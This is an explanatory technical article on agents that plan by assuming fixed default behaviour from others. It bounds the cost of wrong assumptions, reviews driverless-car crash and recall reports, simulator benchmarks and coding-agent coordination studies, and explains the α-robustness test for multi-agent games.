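In the later experiments with a "drop in" action, both agents start outside the grid, so each projection has an unoccupied goal and a useful $E$. But in the real game both agents drop in on their first move, and each lands on the other's goal. If the default on the grid is to stay put, each agent again plans as if the other will never leave.

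In those experiments, an agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a collision, with a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that can never reach its goal and wanders forever therefore loses a discounted total of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$ points. If the collision penalty applies only once, the agent loses the same total whether it crashes at some point or never does, so under its projection it has no reason to avoid the other agent in this state. A larger penalty would make crashing worse than wandering, but the agent still could not reach its goal.

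### What a wrong assumption costs

The others may also follow the default most of the time. Suppose only car A plans in its projection, with Wait as the default, and B goes with probability $q$ in every step. A's plan to go at once then has value $10 - 110q$ instead of 10, which is zero at $q = 1/11$ (about 0.091) and negative for larger $q$.

The plan stops being the best one at a lower probability, about $q = 0.059$. Between 0.059 and $1/11$, A still gains on average by going, so the plan could look sound to someone who checks only whether its average gain is positive. At $q = 1/11$, going is worth nothing on average, while waiting for B to pass is worth 4.5.

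The opposite default tolerates errors much better. If A assumes that B goes, it waits until B has passed. Let $d$ be the probability that B departs from the assumed action in a given step, in this case by waiting. From the earlier formula for waiting, with $q = 1-d$, A's plan is worth

$$\frac{9(1-d)}{1 - 0.9d}$$

which is $0.9d/(1-0.9d)$ less than the 9 points that A expected. At $d = 0.1$, A loses about 0.1 points. The same error rate costs the plan to go at once 11 points, although the two projections promise almost the same return.

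For a larger game, nobody can work out the loss for every plan by hand, but there is a general bound. Fix a plan for one agent. Suppose that in every state the others' joint action differs from the assumed one with probability at most $d$. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the highest and the lowest reward that the agent can get in one step, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest gap, over all states, between the plan's value in the projection and its value in the real game. Three errors contribute to $\varepsilon$:

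- The immediate reward is wrong with probability at most $d$, and by at most $\Delta$, which contributes up to $d\Delta$.
- The next state is wrong with probability at most $d$. Two returns can differ by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, the sum of $\Delta$ over all future steps with discounting, so this contributes up to $\gamma d\Delta/(1-\gamma)$.
- Even if the next state is right, its value in the projection may be off by up to $\varepsilon$, which counts for $\gamma\varepsilon$ one step earlier.

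The first two add up to $d\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. Hence $\varepsilon \le d\Delta/(1-\gamma) + \gamma\varepsilon$, and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{d\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Researchers call results of this type simulation lemmas, after a lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002). The paper considers an agent that learns a model of an unknown MDP and plans in it, and the lemma shows that an approximately correct model gives approximately correct values for every policy. In the projection, the model's physics is exact, and the error comes from the assumptions about the other agents.

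The denominator is squared because the others can depart from the default at any step, and each departure can spoil all the steps that follow. Kearns and Singh show that a discounted return is nearly complete after a number of steps proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)$, apart from a logarithmic factor, so the possible departures and the steps each one can spoil both contribute a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

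The plan also falls short of the best response by at most twice the bound, because the projection may overestimate the value of the agent's own plan by up to $\varepsilon$ and underestimate the value of the best response by up to $\varepsilon$.

At the crossing, rewards range from −100 to 10, so $\Delta = 110$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound on $\varepsilon$ is $11{,}000d$:

| Probability $d$ of a departure per step | Loss of "go at once" | Loss of "wait until the other has passed" | General bound |
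|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.0009 | 11 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.009 | 110 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.10 | 1,100 |
| 1 | 110 | 9 | 11,000 |

For the plan of going at once, the bound is exactly a hundred times too high. It allows for a departure at any step and a loss of 110 points at every step afterwards, but in the crossing game B's move matters to this plan only once and a crash ends the game. For the waiting plan at $d = 0.01$, the bound is about twelve thousand times too high, because it uses only the range of the rewards and ignores how much A loses from each particular mistake. B's hesitation only delays A briefly.

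When $d$ is 0.1 or more, the bound rules nothing out, because the best and worst possible returns would be only 1,100 points apart even if rewards of −100 or 10 could arrive at every step forever. In general, the bound becomes uninformative once $d$ reaches $1-\gamma$. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Fernandez and colleagues use, this happens when the others depart from the default once in a hundred steps. $d$ covers all the other agents together, so if nine robots each depart independently with a probability of 1 per cent, at least one does so in 8.6 per cent of steps.

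In some games the loss comes close to the bound. Suppose a robot gets the highest reward at every step until one of the others leaves its assigned place. After that, a corridor stays blocked for ever and the robot gets the lowest reward at every step. For small $d$, its expected loss is almost $d\Delta/(1-\gamma)^2$. A much tighter bound therefore has to use properties of the particular game, such as that a crossing takes one step or that a blocked corridor soon clears.

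The bound is also of little use when the others plan in the same way. The value of $d$ is small when the other drivers usually do what the planner assumes. If both cars plan with Wait as the default, B is certain to depart from that default in the one state where A relies on it, so $d = 1$. Watching B in other traffic might not reveal this, because B may have waited every time if someone was always already in the crossing.

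## What accidents and experiments show

Companies that run driverless cars in the United States must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Several of their reports describe a car that planned its path using a wrong forecast of another vehicle's movement. Deployed cars use learned forecasts that change as other vehicles move, while the bare projection uses one fixed default. The accidents therefore illustrate what a wrong assumption about another driver can do, but they don't test the formal model. Experiments in simulated traffic, and with language-model agents that edit the same code, come closer to testing it.

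### Wrong forecasts on the road

In an early case, a Google test car hit a public bus in Mountain View, California, on 14 February 2016. The car had stopped in a wide right-hand lane because sandbags around a storm drain blocked its way. To get past them, it had to move left within the lane, where the bus was coming up from behind. *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus* (Pritchard, 2016) reports that the software predicted, and the employee in the driver's seat assumed, that the bus would let the car in. The bus kept going, and the car hit its side. The car was moving at 2 mph and the bus at 15 mph, according to Google's accident report, as summarised in CBS News' *DMV*.

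The Google car's plan matches the plan in the crossing game to go at once on the assumption that the other car waits. The assumption can't have been absurd, since a human at the wheel shared it, but the gap between the bus and the vehicle ahead of it was little more than a car's length. Google acknowledged for the first time that a mistake by its car had led to a collision. It then adjusted the software to expect buses and other large vehicles to yield less often than smaller ones. As Google described it, the change improved the forecast for buses, but the car's plan would still depend on a forecast being right.

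On 23 March 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was behind an articulated bus that was pulling out of a stop in San Francisco. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car first detected both sections of the bus, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software kept predicting that the hidden front would move forward and that the rear would follow it. When the bus slowed, the car braked too late and hit it, because the software gave this prediction more weight than the visible slowing of the rear section. A software release ten weeks earlier had introduced the error, which affected 300 units.

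In an earlier filing, Cruise defended a different forecast, that a speeding vehicle in a right-turn lane would turn right. One of its cars had stopped to leave the vehicle a path, and Cruise argued that the lane reasonably indicated a turn. Most drivers in a turn lane do turn, but a speeding driver is already breaking one rule. Assuming that drivers will follow the rules is therefore less reliable in the situations where a mistake is most dangerous.

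Waymo recalled 444 vehicles after two of its cars hit the same pickup in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. The first car came up behind the pickup while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the car's lane. The car touched the pickup, the tow truck drove on, and several minutes later the second car hit the pickup too. Both contacts happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2024), the software may have incorrectly predicted the motion of a vehicle towed in this position.

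Waymo calls such an arrangement of vehicles exceptionally rare. But both cars ran software with the same flaw and met the same truck, so a second contact within minutes was much less of a coincidence than that rarity suggests. An estimate that treats the cars' errors as independent, like the earlier one for nine robots, would badly understate the chance of two failures in a row.

In the Google and Cruise cases, the software predicted that the other vehicle would leave the road clear. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, reported the opposite error. On 8 April 2025, one of its empty robotaxis collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, injuring no one. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) describes a car that creeps out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. When the robotaxi was travelling at more than 40 mph, its software could make an "inaccurately confident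 prediction" that the car would continue into the lane. The robotaxi could then plan its path around that prediction and be unable to react in time when the car stopped.

At the crossing, wrongly expecting the other car to go was the less harmful mistake, but a car travelling at 40 mph can't stop and wait. It has to commit to a path for the next two seconds, and a path that is safe if the other car pulls out may be unsafe if that car stops. Zoox does not describe the path that its robotaxi chose, so it is unclear how the forecast led to the collision. Still, the case is a reason not to treat "assume that the others will go" as the cautious default everywhere.

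The confidence of the prediction matters as much as which outcome it favors. If the planner had given both outcomes a reasonable probability, it would have had reason to look for a path acceptable in either case, or to slow down until the other driver's intention was clearer. When nearly all the probability is on one outcome, such a path seems like a waste of time. NHTSA's recall letter, *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025), mentions only an inaccurate prediction, not the confidence or the speed.

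Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles. It stopped all driverless operation after the crash, resumed two days later in areas where the maximum speed was below 40 mph, and had new software on every car by 17 April. Because every car in such a fleet runs the same software, a mistake in it affects them all, but the company can correct it quickly with one update.

On 6 December 2025, three driverless Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco in a scene that looks very much like the crossing game. Two appeared to have hit each other, and a third, coming from the other direction, had stopped, according to KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). In KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo confirmed "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn and said it was looking into it.

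Waymo gave no cause for the contact, so the incident is not evidence for any particular planning error. Each car may have expected the other to stay still, but the contact could equally have come from a sensor error or a misjudged distance. The third car may have stopped just because the street was blocked.

### Most crashes have other causes

Recall reports can't show how often wrong forecasts cause crashes, because companies file them only after they have identified a defect. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviews dozens of the crash reports that Waymo submitted to NHTSA between August 2025 and March 2026. It focuses on 78 crashes of driverless Waymos that caused an injury or set off an airbag. The fleet probably drove more than 100 million miles over the period of these crashes.

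| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Someone crashed into a moving Waymo in some other way | 12 |
| The crash did not involve contact with the Waymo | 2 |
| Fault was mixed or unclear | 4 |

In 24 of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or traffic light, so its own forecasts can hardly have mattered. Another 13 involved a moving Waymo, and in six it was yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle. Some of the drivers behind may have wrongly expected the Waymo to keep going. In Phoenix, for example, a Waymo braked and changed lanes after a dog ran into the road, and another vehicle hit it from behind. According to Understanding AI, sudden braking may have surprised the other driver, but the crash report doesn't show whether it did.

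When a Waymo seemed to make a mistake, the mistake was almost always excess caution, such as stopping where it shouldn't have. In one case, a Waymo without clearance for motorways drove onto one because of a routing error and stopped just past the entrance ramp. Two other vehicles later collided as one of them went around it. The stopped Waymo resembles the frozen robot in a crowd, but it stopped because it had reached the limit of where it could operate.

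The review counts only serious crashes, so it doesn't measure how often wrong forecasts lead to minor ones. The two contacts with the towed pickup described in the recalls happened at low speed and caused no injuries, so crashes like these would probably not have been among the 78.

Counts that include minor crashes also suggest that other causes are common. The Los Angeles Times review in *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) found 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in the first part of 2026. The Waymo was stopped in 82 of them and driving straight in 65, and just over 80 per cent of the crashes caused no apparent injuries. The total has risen as Waymo has added cars, but its reported crashes per million miles fell from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. These figures don't record what either driver expected.

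Two driverless cars can also be in the same crash without either having made a mistake. On 16 November 2026, a crash with two Waymos in Phoenix injured three people, one of them critically. Waymo told FOX 10 Phoenix (*Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*) that a truck going over 80 mph on a 35 mph road had hit one of its cars at a traffic light and pushed it into the other. *Video shows crash with 2 Waymos in Arizona that injured 3* describes surveillance footage of a fast-moving truck hitting stopped Waymos, and quotes police as saying that speed appeared to be a factor. Neither car's planning seems to have relied on a false assumption about the other.

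### Replayed and reactive traffic

In a simulator, researchers can keep a car's planner the same and change only how the other vehicles behave. A widely used simulator for this, nuPlan, starts from recordings of real traffic. The planner controls one car, and in the simplest mode every other vehicle repeats its recorded motion, whatever that car does.

Replayed traffic is a single-agent projection whose state includes the elapsed time, so that each vehicle can follow its recording. The planner doesn't know the recordings, so it still has to forecast them. A good score in replay shows that a plan works if nobody reacts to it. Recorded drivers don't brake for a car that cuts into a small gap, even if they would have done so on the road, and they don't respond to a waiting car by making room for it.

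In nuPlan's reactive mode, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its desired speed and the distance and speed of the car in front. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) introduced PDM-Closed, a planner that extends the same formula. It proposes several paths, simulates each internally and drives the one with the best score. Many learned planners instead imitate recorded human driving.

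*CaRL* (2025) compares these approaches on nuPlan's closed-loop score, which combines measures such as collisions, progress and comfort. PDM-Closed scored over 92 out of 100 in both replayed and reactive traffic. The imitation planners scored between 85 and 90 in replayed traffic, the kind they had seen in training, but had difficulty in reactive traffic, where the other cars follow IDM. The CaRL planner, which learned from rewards, scored 91.3 in replayed traffic and 90.6 in reactive traffic, the best results of any learned planner.

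An obvious interpretation is that the imitation planners had come to rely on vehicles that never respond. If so, making the responses more realistic should not help them. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, tried this by replacing the IDM cars with a model trained on recorded driving. In their comparison, the distribution of times to collision in the new traffic differed from the recorded one by about a quarter as much as in IDM traffic. They then ran the same planners in both. On a set of scenes selected for rare and difficult situations, the scores were:

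| Planner | How it works | IDM traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules with learned adjustments | 76.07 | 67.44 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| IDM | Rules | 62.26 | 57.49 |
| Diffusion-Planner | Learned | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF | Learned by imitation | 60.34 | 73.41 |
| RasterModel | Learned | 52.44 | 51.12 |
| Recorded human drive, repeated exactly | – | 68.80 | 85.85 |

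PlanTF gained 13 points among vehicles that reacted more like people, so its low score in IDM traffic can't be due merely to other vehicles reacting. The way IDM cars react is probably part of the reason. An IDM car responds mainly to the vehicle ahead of it and follows the centre of its lane. Peng and colleagues show an IDM car at one junction driving into the path of the planner's car, whereas a car controlled by the learned model moved aside. PDM-Closed may have benefited from the simplicity of IDM traffic, and it scored almost 8 points lower on the hard scenes without that traffic.

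Peng and colleagues conclude that their simulated traffic is a fairer test of how well a planner interacts, and that learned planners do better in it. Four of the five learned planners did improve, but RasterModel did slightly worse. The comparison may also favour planners that imitate human driving. The simulated drivers learned from recorded driving, as the imitation planners did. Only the vehicles that interact most with the planner's car use the learned model, and the rest replay their recordings. A planner that drives as the recorded person did will therefore fit into this traffic well. The repeated human drive scored high even though it doesn't react to anything, which is consistent with this explanation.

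The ranking of the planners depends heavily on the policy assumed for the other drivers. On the hard scenes, the two PDM planners came first in IDM traffic, but Diffusion-Planner and PlanTF overtook them in learned traffic. The gap was wider on a stricter measure: PlanTF got more than half marks on every core criterion in 67 per cent of the hard scenes, compared with 47 per cent for PDM-Closed. On a random selection of scenes, however, PDM-Closed remained the best planner, and its score fell only from 91.64 in IDM traffic to 90.62 in learned traffic. A poor model of the other drivers may therefore do little damage in ordinary scenes.

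In these tests, none of the simulated vehicles runs the same planner as the car under test, so the experiments can't reproduce the failure that occurs when two cars plan the same way.

### Coding agents that work on the same program

Researchers have studied that arrangement with coding agents, language models that can read, edit and run software on their own. Suppose a program sorts a list of names. One developer asks an agent to make the sorting ignore capitalization, and another developer asks a second agent to add a descending order. Each agent can do its job by replacing the same line of code. If both do this at the same time, each replacement works alone, but the two conflict when somebody combines them.

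The example comes from *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which presents ParallACT, a set of 155 such pairs of tasks. In the 85 contradictory pairs, the natural solutions change the same code in incompatible ways, although a joint solution exists. In the 70 complementary pairs, the two pieces of code have to work together, for instance when one agent writes a function that the other agent's code calls.

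In the basic two-agent condition, both agents start from the same code, see only their own task and don't know that anyone else is working. Each therefore plans as if nobody else will change the code, which amounts to a noop default even though no one programmed it as an assumption. For comparison, Mediratta and colleagues gave both tasks to one agent. They tested Claude Opus 4.8 and three open-weight models, whose results they averaged:

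| Share of pairs solved | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open-weight, contradictory | Open-weight, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both tasks and the tests | 98% | 100% | 96% | 97% |
| One agent with both tasks | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Two agents unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |

The agents working in parallel generally wrote code that passed the tests for their own tasks but failed when the researchers tested it combined with the other agents' code. Plans made in the projection fail in the same way when they are carried out alongside other agents' actions.

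Lack of ability probably doesn't explain most of the gap, since the same models solved many more of the task pairs alone. Mediratta and colleagues also traced the single agent's failures to its capabilities and the paired agents' failures to coordination. But the single agent knows both tasks and makes all the edits itself, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from wrong expectations and how much from combining two agents' work.

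Other conditions help to separate them. When two agents took turns, with the second starting from the first's finished code, they solved around half the pairs. Telling an agent only that another agent existed made no significant difference. Knowing that somebody else is changing something doesn't give an agent a forecast it can plan with. At the crossing, too, A needs to know more than that B exists.

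Letting the agents exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss and raised the cost. The agents often wrote about the right things, such as the code that both had to use. But some read the messages too late or not at all, and others agreed on a design and then built something else.

Mediratta and colleagues kept a contradictory pair only if mechanically combining the two separate reference solutions failed. They therefore selected tasks on which acting independently goes wrong, so the 16 per cent does not estimate how often agents succeed in everyday work. The model GPT-5.6 Sol also generated 128 of the 155 pairs, although the researchers checked every one. Unaware agents solved more than half of the complementary pairs, which may be more informative. Two copies of a model that read the same code may choose the same interface without communicating. Identical reasoning can thus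 help when agents need to make matching choices, even though it makes both cars enter the crossing.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier experiment, provides more direct evidence about what agents expect of each other. It tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each agent was assigned one feature, worked in its own copy of the code and could message its partner at any time. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes and ran the tests for both features. Pairs based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 per cent of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

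To find out why, the researchers read 50 failed attempts and assigned each a main cause. They attributed 42 per cent to wrong expectations, 32 per cent to broken commitments and 26 per cent to poor communication. Wrong expectations are cases where one agent has clearly communicated what it is doing, but the other still acts as if that work isn't happening. In one example, agent B announced that it would insert a piece of code at a particular place. Agent A had this information and even planned to call B's code, but edited the file as though that code would not be there.

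The noop default persists here even after the agent has received evidence against it. A planner that computes an explicit projection would at least use whatever policy it was given for B. The language model had a description of B's plan in its input but didn't carry it through into its own plan. Khatua and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that training is partly responsible, because it teaches models to distrust claims they can't check, and an agent can't inspect code in its partner's separate copy.

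The 42 per cent is also uncertain. It represents 21 of the 50 failed attempts sampled, so the true share among all failures could easily lie between 29 and 56 per cent, even if the researchers classified every case correctly. Classifying the cases also requires judgement. If an agent promises a change but doesn't make it, and its partner builds on the promise, the failure could count as a broken commitment by the agent or a wrong expectation by its partner.

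In CooperBench, messages between agents reduced conflicting edits but did not reduce failures by a statistically significant amount. Agents could agree on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code should use, so the result failed. Agents that sent a plan in their first message had conflicts in 29.4 per cent of attempts, against 51.5 per cent for the others. Because the agents chose when to send a plan, planning early may not explain all of this difference, but the difference was significant at seven of eight levels of task difficulty.

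A rerun with GPT-5.5 in May 2026 points to another explanation for some of the failures: in two setups, the bottleneck was combining the code rather than writing it. In the first, agents could fetch each other's changes through Git, a standard tool for sharing code. CooperBench (2026) reports 32 per cent identical patches in this setup, because both agents had copied each other's work and ended up with the solution to one feature, losing the other. In the second, a lead agent combined the changes. It resolved most of the conflicts, but 87 per cent of the remaining failures came from broken or incomplete combinations. Better information about the partner would not have removed these failures, because the agents with Git could already see each other's code.

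In a test by Khatua and colleagues on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 46.5 per cent with three and 30.0 per cent with four. Part of this decline could occur even if the agents did not interfere with each other. If each additional agent brings one more feature that has to work, and features succeed independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, the expected success rates are about 57 per cent for three agents and 47 per cent for four. The observed rates are lower, which suggests that the agents increasingly interfered with each other, although 46 tasks from three groups are a small sample.

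The timing and content of a warning also matter. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compares agents with no coordination, agents warned once a conflict appears, and agents whose work a planner schedules in advance. Agents with the planner did best in every scenario, and agents given a vague warning did about as well as those given none. The researchers tested their own planner on their own scenarios, but the result is consistent with ParallACT, where knowing that a peer existed hardly helped.

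Outside such experiments, coding agents often work at the same time. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites earlier work on 33,596 pull requests, or proposed code changes, by agents. In 79.4 per cent of cases, another agent's pull request was open in the same project at the same time. The study merged pairs of these changes again to see whether they conflicted, and 167 of the 716 pairs it could evaluate did (23 per cent). The sample deliberately over-represented pairs from different kinds of agent, so the overall rate in practice may differ.

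Pairs of code changes from different kinds of agent conflicted in 41.7 per cent of cases, against 19.8 per cent for pairs from the same kind. Much of this difference may come from the projects in which the agents were working, rather than from agents predicting their own kind better. When the study compared both sorts of pair within the same 60 projects, the rates were 43.3 and 28.3 per cent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The test also counts only changes that overlap in the text of the code, so it misses pairs that merge cleanly and then fail to work together.

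## Testing whether every agent can safely plan alone

The coding experiments ran the agents and counted failures to measure how often separately made plans clash. A designer who has an exact model of the game can calculate, before any agent acts, how badly the plans could clash. Fernandez and colleagues propose a measure of this, α-robustness, and a procedure for computing it.

### The definition

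Suppose every agent solves its own projection and follows an optimal policy for it. The game is *α-robust* for agent $i$ if agent $i$'s expected return in the real game is at least $\alpha E_i$ no matter which optimal policies the agents pick, where $E_i$ is agent $i$'s guaranteed utility and $0 < \alpha \le 1$. The game as a whole is α-robust if this holds for every agent.

At α = 1, no agent gets less on average than it planned for. At α = 0.4, each agent is guaranteed at least 40 per cent of its $E$, as long as all the others also plan in their projections. Fernandez and colleagues describe the lost fraction, $1-\alpha$, as what an agent gives up by solving the much easier one-agent problem.

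The crossing game needs a small change to fit this definition, because Fernandez and colleagues assume positive rewards to rule out negative ratios. In the original game, both cars go and each gets −100 rather than the 10 in its projection, so the ratio is −10. Suppose instead that two cars that go together scrape past each other, and each ends up Through with 4 points rather than 10. The projections stay the same, because the other car never moves in them, and $E$ is still 10. Each car's only optimal plan is to go, so each gets 4 and α = 0.4. If the cars crash and each gets 0, the game is not α-robust for any α above 0.

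Both returns are averages, so an α of 0.9 can mean that an agent always arrives one step late, or that it gets its full reward nine times in ten and crashes one time in ten, for a reward of 0.

### Finding the worst combination of plans

In the scraping version each car has one optimal plan, so there is only one outcome to check. Ties make the check harder. Two robots that each have 48,620 shortest routes across a grid have more than two billion pairs of routes between them. The procedure of Fernandez and colleagues avoids listing them:

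1. For each agent, solve the projection. Record $E_i$ and the set $A^{i,*}(s)$ of all optimal actions in every state.
2. For each agent $i$, build a *worst-case MDP*. It has the states and transitions of the real game, but each agent may use only actions from its own set, and a single controller picks all the actions so as to make agent $i$'s return as low as possible.
3. Solve this MDP. The return it leaves to agent $i$ is $F_i$.
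4. Compute $F_i/E_i$ for every agent and take the smallest value.

In symbols, the worst-case MDP for agent $i$ is

$$\mathcal{M}_i = \langle S, \tilde{A}, I, -R^i, P, \gamma \rangle, \qquad \tilde{A}(s) = A^{1,*}(s) \times \dots \times A^{|N|,*}(s)$$

The minus sign before $R^i$ turns finding the lowest return into a maximisation problem, so any method for solving MDPs works. $F_i$ is the negative of the optimal value of $\mathcal{M}_i$, averaged over the starting states.

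The controller also picks agent $i$'s own actions. If two routes are equally good in the agent's projection but one leads into another agent's path, the controller in $F_i$ picks that one. This is reasonable because the agent can't tell from its projection which route to avoid.

The combination of plans that is worst for A may differ from the one that is worst for B. If A and B compete for one charger, $F$ may be zero for both even though one of them always gets to charge.

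### Why the answer is exact

Theorem 1 of Fernandez and colleagues says that the smallest ratio,

$$\alpha^* = \min_i \frac{F_i}{E_i}$$

is the highest α for which the game is α-robust. The proof has two halves.

To see that no higher α works, take the agent with the smallest ratio, say agent 1. Its worst-case MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, which is a table with one joint action for each state and one column for each agent. Each column contains only actions that are optimal in that agent's projection, so it is an optimal policy there. If all the agents follow their columns, agent 1 gets exactly $F_1$. A designer can also replay the table to see where the plans interfere.

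$\alpha^*$ itself works because, whatever optimal policies the agents choose, their joint action in every state is one that the worst-case MDP allows. Agent $i$ therefore gets at least $F_i$, which is at least $\alpha^* E_i$. This is true even if the agents choose at random between tied actions, because no random policy can give agent $i$ less than the worst deterministic one does.

The second half relies on Assumption 1 of Fernandez and colleagues, that every agent acts optimally even in states that never occur in its projection. To see what goes wrong without it, suppose that when both cars go, B passes and gets its 10 points, while A brakes, gets 0 and stays Before. A's projection is unchanged, with $E = 10$. In the real game, A is in a state after one step that never occurs in its projection, because B is Through. The optimal action there is Go, so A gets its 10 points one step late,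 and $F = 9$.

But a plan to go at the start and wait forever if B is ever Through also earns 10 points in the projection, and it earns nothing in the real game. Without Assumption 1, the procedure would still give α = 0.9, while A could end up with 0. Fernandez and colleagues compare the assumption to subgame perfection in game theory, which requires a strategy to be optimal from every position, even positions the players should never reach.

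Some real planners meet the assumption, and others may not. Value iteration finds an optimal action for every state, and a planner that replans at each step finds one for its current state. But a program that stores a plan only for the states it is predicted to reach may take any action in other states, and a learned policy may do the same in states that did not appear in its training.

### Ties

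Two robots meet head-on in a corridor with room to pass, and each can move to the north or south side. They pass and get 10 each if they choose different sides, but block each other for good and get 0 if they choose the same side. In each robot's projection the other stands still in the middle, so either side is worth 10 and is optimal. In the worst combination of these optimal choices, both robots pick the same side, so $F = 0$ and no α above 0 holds. If each robot instead chose a side at random, they would pass half the time and get 5 each on average.

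*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. If robots learned in separate training runs to avoid collisions by swerving, each run would settle on left or right at random, and robots from different runs would crash into each other half the time.

The difference between the worst case and the average is larger if blocked robots can try again. If each robot picks a side at random in every step until they pass, and the discount factor is 0.9, each robot's expected return $v$ satisfies $v = 5 + 0.45v$, so $v$ is about 9.1. Treutlein and colleagues describe an algorithm of this kind, published by Boutilier in 1999, in which agents that share a goal randomise between optimal actions until they happen to coordinate. $F$ is still 0, because always choosing north is also optimal in each projection, and two robots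 that both do so never pass.

The outcome in practice depends on how the software breaks ties. Many programs take the tied action that comes first in a list. If that action is "north", two robots with the same program block each other at every attempt, but if it is "left", each keeps to its own left and they pass. A designer who knows the rule can reduce each robot's set to the action the rule picks, and the same procedure then gives the actual outcome.

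A zero that comes from ties is therefore a warning that the plans leave something undecided. The scraping game, by contrast, has no ties, and both cars are certain to get 4.

When optimal plans tie, a small change in reward can also move α from its worst possible value to its best. If a robot's reward for passing on the left is 9.99 instead of 10, keeping right is the only optimal plan, so the robots always pass and α = 1.

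### When the projections are solved only approximately

Because value iteration gives only approximate values, Fernandez and colleagues work with a lower bound $\underline{V}_i$ and an upper bound $\overline{V}_i$ on the optimal values of each projection. They keep every action that passes the test

$$R|_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P|_i(s,a,s')\,\overline{V}_i(s') \;\ge\; \underline{V}_i(s)$$

The left side is the most optimistic estimate of the action's value, and the right side is the most pessimistic estimate of the best action's value. An optimal action always passes. *Topological Value Iteration Algorithms* (2014) uses the same principle, which it credits to Bertsekas, to speed up planning by eliminating actions that fail.

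The enlarged sets give the controller more ways to harm agent $i$, so they cannot raise the worst-case return. Call the resulting return $\underline{F}_i$, and let $\overline{E}_i$ be the upper bound on $E_i$ that follows from $\overline{V}_i$. Then the smallest value of $\underline{F}_i/\overline{E}_i$ is a lower bound on $\alpha^*$.

If every computed value is within $\tau$ of the true one, the designer gets the two bounds by adding and subtracting $\tau$, and the test becomes the earlier rule with a margin of $(1+\gamma)\tau$. *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Graur, Sidford and Tu, 2026) proves that no optimal policy uses an action outside this margin.

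The designer can find $\tau$ without knowing the true values. *Bounding Fixed Points of Set-Based Bellman Operator and Nash Equilibria* (2020) restates a standard stopping rule for value iteration. If every value changes by less than $\epsilon$ in a round, the error after that round is less than $\epsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 9 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 99 at $\gamma = 0.99$. To get $\tau = 0.01$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, the program has to continue until the values change by only about 0.0001 per round.

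In the scraping game, if the computed values are right, the test still excludes Wait at $\tau = 0.5$, and the lower bound is $4/10.5$, about 0.38, which is close to the true value of 0.4. At $\tau = 0.6$ the test allows Wait, so the controller can make both cars wait forever, and the bound drops to 0. This bound is correct but useless, and the remedy is to run more rounds. In the corridor where the left side gives a reward of 9.99, $\tau$ must be below about 0.005 for the bound to exceed 0.

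According to Graur and colleagues, no known formula gives in advance an accuracy that is sure to separate the optimal actions from the rest. Their algorithm instead discards actions that it can prove suboptimal, recomputes values for what remains, and repeats until it has an exactly optimal policy. If value iteration solves the worst-case MDP only approximately, the designer has to account for that error too, as with the projections, by subtracting it from $\underline{F}_i$.

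The method of Fernandez and colleagues needs the values of all the actions, but reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from trial and error, usually yields just one good policy. They suggest using the critic, the part of some learning systems that estimates values. Without a proven bound on the critic's errors, however, the resulting α is only an estimate.

### Agents that are slightly suboptimal

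Even with exact values, a real agent may settle for a nearly optimal plan. Fernandez and colleagues suggest allowing for this by adding to each set all actions that are at most β worse than the best one. In the corridor where moving left yields 9.99, a β of 0.01 is enough to lower α from 1 to 0.

A small β per action can also add up to a large loss. Graur and colleagues' results imply that an agent giving up at most β in every state can lose up to $\beta/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The crossing game reaches this limit. A car loses 1 point by waiting one step, so β = 1 allows Wait, but a car that waits at every step ends up with 0 instead of 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the total loss can be a hundred times β.

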